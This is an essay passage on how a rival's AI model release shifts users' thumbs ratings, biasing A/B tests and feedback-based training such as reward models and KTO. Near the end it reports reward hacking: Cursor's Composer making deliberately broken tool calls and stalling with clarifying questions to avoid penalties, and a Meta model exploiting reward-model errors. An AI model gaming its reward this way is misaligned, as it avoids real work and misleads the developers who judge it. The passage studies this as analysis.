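The last row of the table is the least certain, and the closest evidence on it comes from research on online reviews. In *Self-Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, Li and Hitt (2008) found that most books' ratings on Amazon declined after publication. They explain that early buyers often already like the author or subject and later buyers are less enthusiastic, so the average falls although the book is the same. A rival's release could instead raise an AI product's average rating by drawing away the less enthusiastic users and leaving the fans.

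Godes and Silva (2012) reached a different result in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, also with Amazon book reviews. Once they accounted for the calendar date of each review, ratings tended to rise with the time a book had been on sale. But when they held time, the reviewer and the book constant, ratings still fell from one review to the next. One of their explanations is that as reviews from different kinds of people accumulate, buyers have more trouble finding the opinions relevant to them, so more of them buy books that don't suit them. The trend in thumbs data can also change direction depending on what the company holds constant. For example, a model that has been in service for six months has longer-standing users and also faces newer rivals.

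Moe and Schweidel (2012), in *Online Product Opinions*, modelled the decision to post a rating separately from the rating itself. People were more likely to post when existing ratings were positive and less likely when they were negative. Occasional posters tended to go along with earlier opinions, while frequent posters tried to stand out from them. In simulations, two groups of customers with the same median opinion produced very different ratings over time if one group contained a core of active posters who became increasingly negative.

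Users of AI assistants normally can't see one another's thumbs ratings, so they can't follow or react against them. But a small group of active users could still have a worrying amount of influence, because so few answers get a rating. In the Google study, users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns. If ten especially active users had given five of those ratings each, losing them to a rival beforehand would have reduced the data by about a quarter.

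## What randomised tests remove and what they leave

A company usually can't tell which of its users have tried a rival, but it can still compare two versions of its product fairly by assigning users to them at random during the same weeks. Each group will then contain about the same share of coders, frequent complainers and people who also use the rival. A rival's release affects the ratings of both groups, and the company looks only at the difference between their ratings.

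### What random assignment cancels

Suppose a fraction e of raters have tried the rival and have the standard s₁, while the rest have the standard s₀. The expected gap in thumbs-up share between a new version B and an old version A is

gap = e·[σ(q_B − s₁) − σ(q_A − s₁)] + (1 − e)·[σ(q_B − s₀) − σ(q_A − s₀)].

Random assignment gives both versions the same e, so each bracket compares the two versions against a single standard. If every user finds B better, both brackets are positive and B should win, whatever the rival has done. In the earlier example, the successor would have gained 12 points (62% against 50%) in an A/B test run after the rival's release, instead of losing 11.

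Random assignment makes the groups match only on average. With 1,000 raters per version, of whom about 20% have tried the rival, the share who have tried it will typically differ between the groups by about 1.8 percentage points. If trying the rival lowers a user's chance of giving a thumbs-up from 73% to 50%, that imbalance shifts the measured difference in thumbs-up rates between versions by about 0.4 points, which the usual margin of error already covers.

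Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *Novelty and Primacy*, which describes Microsoft's testing system. They write that the effects of competitors' moves are spread randomly across both groups and so do not affect the result. They later warn that a change may interact with competing products, which could alter its effect. These statements are compatible because randomisation stops the timing of a rival's release from favouring one version, but the release can still change how much the difference between the versions matters to users.

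Each user should also keep the same version throughout the test. If the company assigned versions separately for each conversation, users would see both, and the better version would become an outside option for the worse one.

### The same improvement, different gains

The table shows what an A/B test would find for the same two versions under four different standards.

| Users' standard (s) | Old version (q = 1.0) | New version (q = 1.5) | Gain |
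|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 92% | 95% | 2.8 points |
| 0 | 73% | 82% | 8.7 points |
| 1.5 | 38% | 50% | 12.2 points |
| 4.0 | 5% | 8% | 2.8 points |

The gain is largest for borderline answers, where the rating curve is steepest. It shrinks when users approve or reject nearly everything.

Companies therefore can't rank improvements by the points they gained in different months. Suppose one team tests a half-unit improvement when the standard, s, is −1.5 and gains 2.8 points. A rival's release then raises s to 1.5, and another team improves the same earlier version by 0.3 units and gains 7.3 points, more than twice as many for a smaller improvement.

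Adding the gains from successive tests is also unreliable. Suppose the company replaces a version of quality 1.0 with one of quality 1.5 while the standard s is 0, and the test shows a gain of 8.7 points. A rival then raises the standard to 1.0. The company moves to quality 2.0, and the second test shows a gain of 10.9 points. The unrounded gains add up to 19.5 points, but the thumbs-up share is 73% both before the first replacement and after the second. Even if the standard had stayed at 0, the share would have risen by only 15 points.

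Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a better scale for such comparisons because the two versions differ by 0.5 in every row of the table. The scale works less well when users' standards differ from one another. If half the raters have s = −1.5 and half have s = 1.5, the versions average 65% and 73%, and their log-odds differ by only 0.35. A release that reaches only some users can therefore shrink the measured gain even in log-odds.

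The standard also affects how much data a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 1,100 ratings per version when s = −1.5 but only about 250 when s = 1.5. If users rate 0.6% of turns, as in Google's coding assistant, that means roughly 190,000 and 42,000 turns per version, respectively. A team comparing the same two versions might therefore find no significant gain before a rival's release but find one afterwards.

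### When the winner changes

In the examples so far, the new version has been better at everything, but most real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose version X has a quality of 2.0 on code and 0.0 on writing, version Y has 1.0 on code and 0.8 on writing, and the two tasks are equally common. Users start with a standard of 0 for both. A rival then releases an excellent coding model, which raises the standard for code to 1.5 and leaves the standard for writing unchanged.

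| | Code | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X before the release | 88% | 50% | 69.0% |
| Y before the release | 73% | 69% | 71.1% |
| X after the release | 62% | 50% | 56.1% |
| Y after the release | 38% | 69% | 53.4% |

Before the release, Y wins by two points overall. Most users accept the code that either version writes, so X's better code gives it a lead of only 15 points on coding, less than the 19 points it trails by on writing. After the release, most users still accept X's code but not Y's, so X's lead on coding grows to 24 points and X wins overall.

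Y loses its lead when the standard for code reaches about 0.44. It would regain the lead above about 2.56, because users would then reject most of the code from both versions. Both tests measure their own period correctly, but a company that chose Y before the release would be serving the less popular version afterwards.

Users may also take their coding questions to the rival. If code falls from 50% to 40% of rated answers, Y still scores higher after the release, by 56.5% to 54.9%. The same overall result can come from different combinations of users' standards and questions, so the company needs results for each task.

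### Novelty, habit and rising standards

Results can also change during a test because users get used to the new version. A novelty effect is a temporary response to something new, such as clicking on a new button out of curiosity. A primacy effect occurs when people used to the old version do worse with the new one at first, then improve as they learn.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news homepage with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the one next to it by 27%. The increase in clicks on the button then shrank rapidly each day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that users had been clicking in confusion, expecting the button to work as before. Microsoft stopped the test early. In another test, a page about an app's new features appeared to lower views of the regular page by 5.1% over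 the first three days. By the third week the difference was 1.2% and no longer statistically significant.

Users could like a new AI model's style for a week just because it's new, and those who have learned how to phrase requests for the old model could need time to adjust. Randomisation doesn't remove either effect, because both groups have the same history with the old model but only one has to switch.

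A real improvement also loses its advantage in thumbs ratings as users' standards catch up with it, an effect called the hedonic treadmill. Suppose each user's standard is a running average of the quality of the answers they have seen, in which each new answer has a weight of 0.01. Users have settled at a standard of 1.0 with an old version of quality 1.0, which gets 50% thumbs-up. A new version of quality 1.5 gets 62% at first, 56% after 69 answers and 52% after 200, while the old version stays at 50%. The decline looks like a novelty effect, although the new version's answers are still half a unit better. If the company extended the test until the effect settled, as experimenters often do, it would conclude that it had barely improved the model.

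In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google advertising researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) developed two ways to measure how experience changes users. They wanted to know whether people who see many poor adverts learn to ignore all adverts. One method is to give both groups the same version for a period after the test, so any remaining difference must come from what they saw earlier. In the example above, users who had fully adjusted to the new version and then went back to the old one would give the old one 38% thumbs-up, compared with 50% from users who had never left it.

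The other method works while the test is running. Each day, the company gives the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally get the old one, and compares their ratings with those of the group that has had the new version all along. Both groups use the same version on the same day and differ only in their experience with it. In the example, the fresh users would give the new version 62% and the experienced ones 50%.

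Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' willingness to click on adverts moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, as a running average would. Each study usually took about three months. The results led Google to halve the number of adverts on its mobile search pages over two years, which benefited both users and the business. An AI company could use both methods to measure how a better version changes the ratings of a weaker one, although rating an answer is different from clicking on an advert. The company can't assign people to a rival's product so easily.

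Sadeghi and colleagues propose a cheaper method that needs only the two ordinary groups. It estimates how much users have adjusted by time t as

(new version at t − new version at the start) − (old version at t − old version at the start).

A rival's release can distort this estimate. If the standard rises from 0 to 1.0 during a test, the thumbs-up rate falls from 82% to 62% for a new version of quality 1.5, and from 73% to 50% for an old one of quality 1.0. The new version's rate falls by 3.6 points less, so users seem to be growing to like it, even though nobody's view of the difference between the versions has changed. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish learning from other reasons an effect might vary over time.

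Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that most suspected novelty and primacy effects at Microsoft were statistical artefacts. Early results vary widely, and a running total drifts towards its final value as data accumulate, which can look like a trend. The researchers found no test in which these effects had turned a significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction.

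More recent figures are less reassuring about the size of effects. Microsoft's *External Validity of Online Experiments* (2024) compared results after 7 and 14 days for measures that were significant after the first week. The 14-day result fell outside the 7-day 95% confidence interval 9% of the time, compared with about 0.6% expected for simple averages with a stable effect. Selecting significant results favours early estimates that chance has inflated, but the pattern was similar without that restriction. Some effects moved up and down with no steady trend, so novelty and primacy can't explain all the instability. Rivals' releases might explain some of it, but Microsoft did not examine them.

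### Carry-over from earlier tests

Users can also carry the effects of one test into the next. Many testing systems divide users into fixed groups, called buckets, and reuse them. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that ran for 47 days. For about three weeks after it ended, the two groups still differed in how often they visited. In another test, a bug gave one group very poor results, and that group had not fully recovered after three months.

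Those tests measured visits, but an earlier experiment could also affect later ratings. Suppose one bucket spends May with an excellent experimental model and ends the month with a standard of 0.5, while another bucket's standard stays at 0. In June, the company tests two versions on these buckets, both of quality 1.0. Users in the first bucket give their version 62% thumbs-up and users in the second give theirs 73%, so the company measures an 11-point difference between two equally good versions.

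Assigning users afresh for every test remedies this by spreading the people from the May test across both groups. Kohavi and colleagues also recommend comparing the new groups' behaviour in the days before the test, when both had the same product. If the groups already differ, the company can draw them again. This check needs enough earlier thumbs ratings, which may take longer to collect than clicks.

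### Users who leave one version

Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but they can diverge if one version drives more people away. Suppose each version has 1,000 users who rate it once a week. The old version satisfies 750 of them and the new one 720. After the first week, 100 of the new version's 280 dissatisfied users leave for a rival, while nobody leaves the old one. In the second week, the new version gets 720 thumbs-up from 900 raters, or 80%, compared with 75% for the old version, even though it satisfied fewer of its original users.

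When a rival releases a model, the two versions in a randomised test are more likely to lose different numbers of users, because dissatisfied users have a new alternative. The same two versions could lose equal numbers in a month with no release and very different numbers after one.

In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar problem for a streaming service. They took two weeks of click data from 41,768 users and added an imaginary change that increased clicks on adverts at first but drove people away. Among active users, the change appeared to add 0.32 clicks in the first week and almost none in the long run. When the calculation included the future clicks lost when people left, the total effect was −0.70. The size of the loss depends on the departure rates they chose, but the example shows how an average over active users can hide it.

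A company measuring clicks can count a user who has left as zero, but a thumbs-up share has no such natural value, because an absent user neither approves nor disapproves. Counting thumbs-up per user originally assigned to each group would restore the correct order in the example, with 720 against 750, but only because everyone there rates equally often. In practice, the company should also compare how many people in each group still use the product and how many still rate it. If either number differs between the groups, the two averages may describe different kinds of people.

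Some engagement measures have the same weakness. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes seven-day tests at Meta in which one of the two main measures covers only people who engaged at all.

Measures of activity can also rise when a product gets worse. When a bug made Bing's results very poor, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. Kohavi and colleagues expected such users to move to competitors over time, and recommended tracking how often people come back. In an AI product, the return rate would help show whether a higher thumbs-up share came from better answers or from the loss of unhappy users.

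### Groups that stay on an old version

Short tests can't show effects that build up over many months. Such effects are hard to measure in products that change quickly (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020, *Measuring Long-Term Treatment Effects*). One solution is a holdback group, a random sample of users who keep the old version while everyone else gets the new one. Facebook has a holdback group that sees none of the changes under test, which it uses to measure the combined effect of many experiments (Collis, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*).

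A holdback group avoids having to add gains from different months. In the earlier example, the company moved from quality 1.0 to 2.0 in two steps while the standard rose from 0 to 1.0. A group still using the first version would now give it 50% thumbs-up, and everyone else would give the latest version 73%. The company would measure a 23-point gain under the current standard, although its overall thumbs-up share had not moved.

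That calculation assumes that both groups judge answers by the same standard, which becomes less likely over time. People in the holdback group have seen only the weaker answers, so they may be easier to please, which would make the gain look smaller. The most demanding of them may also leave. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that such losses, along with unstable user identifiers and misleading trends, can affect a long test's result more than the real difference between the versions.

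Microsoft also uses reverse experiments, which return some users to the old version after a launch. These people have used the new version, so their standards should be closer to everyone else's. Comparing their ratings of the old version with the holdback group's would show how much having used the new version affects ratings. But people who lose a version they liked may also press thumbs-down in protest, as some ChatGPT users may have done when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

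### Controls from another period

Medical researchers have done the most thorough work on comparison groups from different periods. In a platform trial, several treatments share one control group, and new treatments can join while the trial is running. When a treatment joins late, the control group already includes patients who enrolled earlier, called non-concurrent controls. Using their data saves time and money, but these patients were not randomly assigned between the control and the new treatment.

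*Developing generic templates to shape the future* lists reasons outcomes might change between the periods: different patients, changes in the disease, a new standard of care or a new way of assessing results. Thumbs ratings can change for similar reasons, through differences in who rates, what they ask, which rivals they have used and how the product presents the buttons.

*On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2022) describes an even closer parallel in depression trials, where patients report their own symptoms. If promising treatments join the trial and few patients receive the placebo, patients may expect more from their treatment, which can change the placebo group's results even though the placebo is the same.

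Simply pooling control ratings from before and after a rival's release can hide a real improvement. Suppose the old model got 73% thumbs-up before the release and 50% afterwards, with half its ratings from each period. Its pooled share is 61.5%. If the successor gets 62% after the release, it appears to have gained only half a point, although it scored 12 points higher than the old model did in the same period.

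Bofill Roig and colleagues analyse a correction that uses a second treatment present in both periods. It estimates the current control result as

(1 − ϱ)·(control now) + ϱ·[control before + (other treatment now − other treatment before)].

The weight ϱ depends on the group sizes. The term in square brackets adjusts the earlier control result by the change in the other treatment's results between the two periods. In one design with equal numbers of control and first-treatment patients in both periods, ϱ is 0.25 and the variance of the estimate falls by 25%.

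The correction is unbiased if the passage of time affects all the groups equally on the scale the statistical model uses, which is log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose another version of quality 2.5 was in service throughout, and its thumbs-up share fell from 92% to 82% when the standard rose by one unit. If the company subtracts that fall of about 11 points from the old model's 73%, it gets 62% and again finds no improvement in the successor. In log-odds, both models' shares fell by exactly 1.0, and subtracting that from the old model's starting value gives the correct 50%.

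Even a correction in log-odds fails if a rival affects the versions differently. When the standard rose only for code, X's overall log-odds fell by 0.56 and Y's by 0.76, so a correction based on one would be wrong for the other. Bofill Roig and colleagues found in simulations that unequal trends can produce more false positives than planned. They also tried a model that let the first treatment have its own trend, but the earlier controls then contributed nothing to the estimate. Any company that uses an unchanged model to correct ratings from different periods also assumes equal trends.

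### When a rival launches during a test

Suppose the rival launches its coding model halfway through a test of X and Y. If all users change their standard at once and each half of the test supplies the same number of ratings, X averages 62.6% over the whole test and Y averages 62.2%. The company would see a near tie and might pick either version, without knowing that Y was ahead before the launch and X was ahead after it.

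Splitting the results by date reveals the change, provided the company compares X with Y within each period. The company needs about 5,000 ratings per version for an 80% chance of detecting X's later lead of 2.7 points. If it also splits the results by task, it needs only about 60 code ratings per version to detect X's 24-point lead on code, and it can see where the two versions differ.

The company should also split the results by exposure to the rival's model, which is harder. It can survey a random sample of each group about the AI products they use, but a disappointing version may send people to the rival, so those who tried the rival during the test may not be comparable across the groups. It is safer to ask people before the test which assistants they use and sort them by their answers, since those who already use the rival's products are the most likely to try its new model. If the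 rival launches in some countries earlier than in others, the company can compare results by country without a survey.

If the launch raised or lowered both versions' ratings without changing which one rated higher on any important task, the company can probably keep its decision. It should extend the test if the gap between the versions is still changing or if there are too few ratings from after the launch. But a longer test isn't always more precise. In Microsoft's data, adding a second week increased the margin of error 17% of the time, a sign that the second week differed from the first. So the company should report the period after the launch separately instead of averaging it with the rest of the test.

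If the winner changed, or the choice depends on a small gap, a new test is better. It should run both versions at the same time and assign users afresh, because reusing the old groups would carry over whatever those users had learned from X and Y. It is best run once use of the rival has levelled off. That could take a while, since subscribers in Egan and colleagues' card data were still switching at a higher rate in the second month after major releases.

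## What happens when the ratings are used for training

An A/B test compares two versions over the same few weeks. Training needs far more ratings, and users rate so few answers that a company may have to collect them over months. One training set can then mix ratings from before and after a rival's release. The training method determines whether the change in users' standards affects what the assistant learns.

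### Choices between two answers

In a comparative rating, the user applies the same standard to both answers. Answer A exceeds it by q_A − s and answer B by q_B − s. If the choice depends on the difference, the chance of choosing A is

σ((q_A − s) − (q_B − s)) = σ(q_A − q_B).

When people choose between two answers, their standard cancels out because it applies equally to both. Training on choices usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO*. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict which answers people chose. A new model release that makes everyone judge more harshly doesn't affect those differences, which fits the nearly flat ranking on Chatbot Arena.

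A release can still change comparative ratings by changing what people want. Before her week with the rival, the analyst might have preferred a short summary to a longer one that listed conflicting clauses. Afterwards she might prefer the longer one. This would change q_A − q_B, and the company would want its reward model to learn that change.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training on rankings as common practice. He also notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong. Thumbs ratings give some indication of whether an answer was good enough, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such yes-or-no labels are cheaper and more plentiful than choices between answers.

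A company could try to get the benefits of both by building pairs from its thumbs data, matching an answer that got a thumbs-up with one that got a thumbs-down. If exactly one of two answers got a thumbs-up, the chance that it was A is

σ((q_A − s_A) − (q_B − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the standards at the time of each rating. They cancel only if they are equal. If the two answers are equally good but the standard rose from 0 to 1.0 between the ratings, the earlier answer wins 73% of such pairs.

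### Reward models fitted to pooled thumbs

A reward model trained directly on thumbs data has the same problem. Suppose users rate 1,000 answers before a rival's release and 1,000 after it. Long and short answers are equally good, and approval of both falls from 80% to 70%. The company's answers also become shorter, so long ones make up 70% of the rated answers before the release and 30% afterwards.

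| | Before the release | After it | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 700 ratings, 80% thumbs-up | 300 ratings, 70% thumbs-up | 1,000 ratings, 77% thumbs-up |
| Short answers | 300 ratings, 80% thumbs-up | 700 ratings, 70% thumbs-up | 1,000 ratings, 73% thumbs-up |

The reward model learns to score long answers higher, even though length is not why they were rated better. The four-point gap is the ten-point fall in approval multiplied by 0.4, the difference between the share of long answers rated before the release (0.7) and the share of short ones (0.3). Collecting more ratings makes this false result look more certain. With about 1,800 ratings each for long and short answers, the gap has an 80% chance of passing the usual significance test. If the company's answers had become longer over time instead of shorter, the reward model would have penalised length.

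Adding each rating's date to the data could reveal the mistake, but a reward model normally receives only the conversation. Han and colleagues, for instance, gave theirs up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message and the answer.

The distortion is larger if the company changes models at about the time of the release, because all the old model's ratings predate the release. In the earlier example, an old model of quality 1.0 got 73% thumbs-up, and its better successor got 62% from harsher users. A reward model that learns to distinguish the two models by style will score the old model's answers higher. Training on those scores would make the successor more like the weaker model it replaced.

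A change in the standard doesn't always do harm, however. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best way of answering, because every answer to that prompt gains or loses equally. If a rival makes users harsher about code, the reward model may learn to score all code answers lower, but the best one still scores highest. The change does harm when it coincides with a trait of the answers, such as their length or style.

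### Subtracting an average

In reinforcement learning, training programs usually subtract a baseline from each reward so that only answers with rewards above the baseline become more likely. One simple baseline is the average reward in the current batch of ratings.

If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the average rating is 0.8 before the release and 0.7 after it. Subtracting each period's average gives a thumbs-up a value of +0.2 and a thumbs-down −0.8 before the release, and +0.3 and −0.7 after it. Long and short answers then both average zero in each period, so long answers no longer falsely look better. They do again if one batch covers both periods, because the average is then 0.75, and long answers average 0.02 above it and short ones 0.02 below.

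*REINFORCE++* (2025) uses this kind of batch-wide correction when there is only one answer to each prompt. The batch average ignores differences between prompts, so if users rate code more harshly, most code answers fall below it. When the current model wrote all the answers, this mostly adds noise, because a penalty that applies equally to every possible answer to a prompt doesn't favour any of them, and its effects cancel out over many samples.

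In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) replace the average reward with a running estimate of the expected reward that adapts as the model changes. They tested it on reasoning tasks. With live ratings, a rival's release would change how users rate the model without changing the model itself, so the estimate could stay too high for a while.

Group-relative methods use a more exact baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known one, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. According to *OR Else* (2026), the program also divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. If one user had judged every answer by the same standard, that standard would largely cancel out, as it does when a user chooses between two answers.

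Users of a real product rarely rate a group of answers to the same request, because they see only one answer and may ignore it. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) makes this point about AI agents and proposes a substitute. The agent makes further attempts at the task in isolated copies of the saved situation, and the user's one reaction helps to score them. The attempts can then be compared, but their scores still depend on the standard the user applied in that one reaction.

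Companies can use group-relative methods with a reward model, which can score as many answers as they like, but the reward model's errors remain. In the pooled example, the log-odds of a thumbs-up are 1.21 for long answers and 0.99 for short ones. In a group of two long and two short answers that are equally good, the long ones score 0.11 above the mean and the short ones 0.11 below it. Dividing by the spread turns these scores into about +1 and −1. A real difference of two units would give the same values, so the division can turn a small false preference into a strong push towards longer answers.

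### Learning from single labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, trains the assistant on good and bad labels without a separate reward model. Lambert names it as a method suited to thumbs data, and the documentation of a widely used training library, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, still covers it. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO also uses a reference point, but it differs from the standard a user applies when rating a response.

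For an answer y to a prompt x, let

r = ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the model in training writes the answer and π_ref is the probability that its starting version would. A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. KTO assigns each labelled answer a value,

- σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is good,
- σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is bad,

and adjusts the model to increase these values. The constant β sets how quickly the value levels off. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over answers the model would now write, a quantity known as the KL divergence. To save time, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt. They average the results, replace a negative average with zero, and use the same z₀ for the whole batch.

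The reference point, z₀, comes from the model so that training can't succeed just by making all kinds of answers more likely. That would raise r for the good answers, but z₀ would rise too and nothing would be gained. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A user's expectation couldn't directly replace z₀, because r measures changes in the model's probabilities and a click doesn't record what the user expected. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. They add that a real person's reference point would give too much weight to answers the person had recently rated. The calculation doesn't include answers from a rival's model.

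KTO would therefore learn the same false lesson from the long and short answers. Its designers recommend weighting the labels so that good ones have between 1 and 1.5 times the total influence of bad ones. The example has 1,500 thumbs-up and 500 thumbs-down, so giving each thumbs-down a weight of 3 makes the totals equal. At the start of training, when every label has an equal effect before weighting, the net effect is to make long answers more likely (770 − 3 × 230 = +80) and short ones less likely (730 − 3 × 270 = −80).

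In published tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers. But most of KTO's labels came from splitting existing pairs into a good answer and a bad one, so the results don't show how it handles users whose standards change over time. KTO also gives little weight to labels that contradict the model very strongly, which protects it from stray clicks but helps less when a new release makes many users slightly harsher.

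### Fixed thresholds

Some companies use scores to decide which answers to train on. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and developers keep the best answer if its score reaches a set level. Nie and colleagues select some of the training data for Meta's AI characters this way.

A fixed cutoff for training answers is risky if the scores are predicted approval rates and the company updates the reward model with recent clicks. Suppose the program keeps answers with at least 70% predicted approval, and the best answers typically reach 75% on code and 85% on writing. A rival's coding model then raises users' standard for code, and predicted approval of the same code answers falls to 65%. Those answers drop out of the training data, so the assistant gets fewer good examples of coding just when its competition in coding has become stronger.

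Scores from comparative ratings avoid this drop, but fixed levels are still unreliable because comparisons determine only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The overall level can vary arbitrarily from one prompt to the next. Nie and colleagues found that long conversations got systematically lower scores. When they selected prompts with low average scores to find difficult ones, role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times too often. They switched to selecting the prompts whose answers varied most in score.

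Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, put a threshold into the reward itself. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a developer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

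0.75p − 0.25(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and most of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

With a reward like this, users' standard affects what the model does even if every rating is recent. If a rival's better suggestions raise the standard by half a unit, a suggestion's chance of acceptance could fall from 30% to 21%, and training will teach the model to withhold it. Subtracting a batch average doesn't prevent this, because showing nothing still earns 0 while showing the suggestion now earns less. Developers may want the model to withhold it, since people used to better suggestions could find mediocre ones more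 distracting. But the company could mistake the change for a decline in the model's ability.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In 2026 Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the updated model for regressions and releases it if the results are good.

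Most of the reactions Cursor reports are things users do while working. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. A developer who deletes an edit or complains about it is judging one answer, as with a thumbs-down, so the reaction can depend on what else the developer has used.

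Collecting ratings over a few hours solves much of the pooling problem. If approval falls by ten points over 30 days, it falls by only about 0.07 points in five hours, so there is almost no change in users' standards that a trait like length could coincide with. The current version also writes nearly all the answers it learns from. Jackson and colleagues value this because training on an earlier version's answers makes it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

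Short cycles also have weaknesses. Each batch covers only part of the day, so its users may live in different places and do different work from users in the next batch. If a rival's launch makes developers briefly impatient, or draws the most demanding ones away for an afternoon, Composer can change before anyone knows whether the reaction will last. Training on months of data would average out such episodes.

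Cursor's users can also easily switch to rival models. ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, a page that tracks the editor's prices, listed access to frontier models as a paid feature in September 2026, and Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* now prominently features xAI's Grok. A developer can use a stronger model on one file and Composer on the next, or keep the hardest tasks for the stronger model, which leaves Composer with easier ones to learn from. All these requests go through Cursor's editor, so the company could check whether developers who had just used another model reacted differently to Composer than those who hadn't. Jackson and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

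They do report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its makers intended. Composer often has to call tools, such as one that reads a file. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so on tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make broken calls to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the other case, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of answers with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

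Neither case involved a rival, but a rival could make such behaviour more likely. In both cases, Composer could avoid being judged, just as Tab can by showing nothing. When users become harsher, the reward for attempting a task falls, while the reward for avoiding it stays the same. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users quickly expose reward hacking because they are trying to get work done, and that a reward that captures what users want can only lead to a better model. But a reward that falls when a competitor improves doesn't fully capture what users want, so the argument doesn't fully apply to it.

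Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user checks the result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. The longer wait would also give users more time to try the same task elsewhere before they judge Composer's work.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta reached a more cautious conclusion about thumbs data. CharacterFlywheel is its process for improving the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of these models. The main reward used to train them came from trained annotators' choices between answers. Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with the annotators' preferences.

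Nie and colleagues still found thumbs models unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours wordy answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can score the type of conversation instead of the answer.
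- The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier messages.

The first bias is the opposite of Composer's, which led to too many questions, so the direction of the error depends on how a company turns reactions into rewards. The last two biases show how the alternatives available to users could affect training. If people take one kind of conversation to a rival model, or come back from the rival already annoyed, the labels change for reasons unrelated to the answer. Meta's models picked up patterns of this sort.

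Meta's twelfth version is an example of training that follows a reward model too far. The reward model for user traffic scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions had win rates of 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, one measure of engagement rose by 0.05% and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the new version exploited the reward model's errors. They don't single out thumbs data, and thumbs predictions only help to rank candidate answers in rejection sampling. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

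Meta's week-long tests, which typically gave 10% of traffic to each version, made the failure visible. They measured the average share of days on which people engaged and the amount of engagement among those who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch did better than the one before. Meta's chart also shows cumulative engagement rising, but Nie and colleagues caution that model updates don't explain all of the growth.

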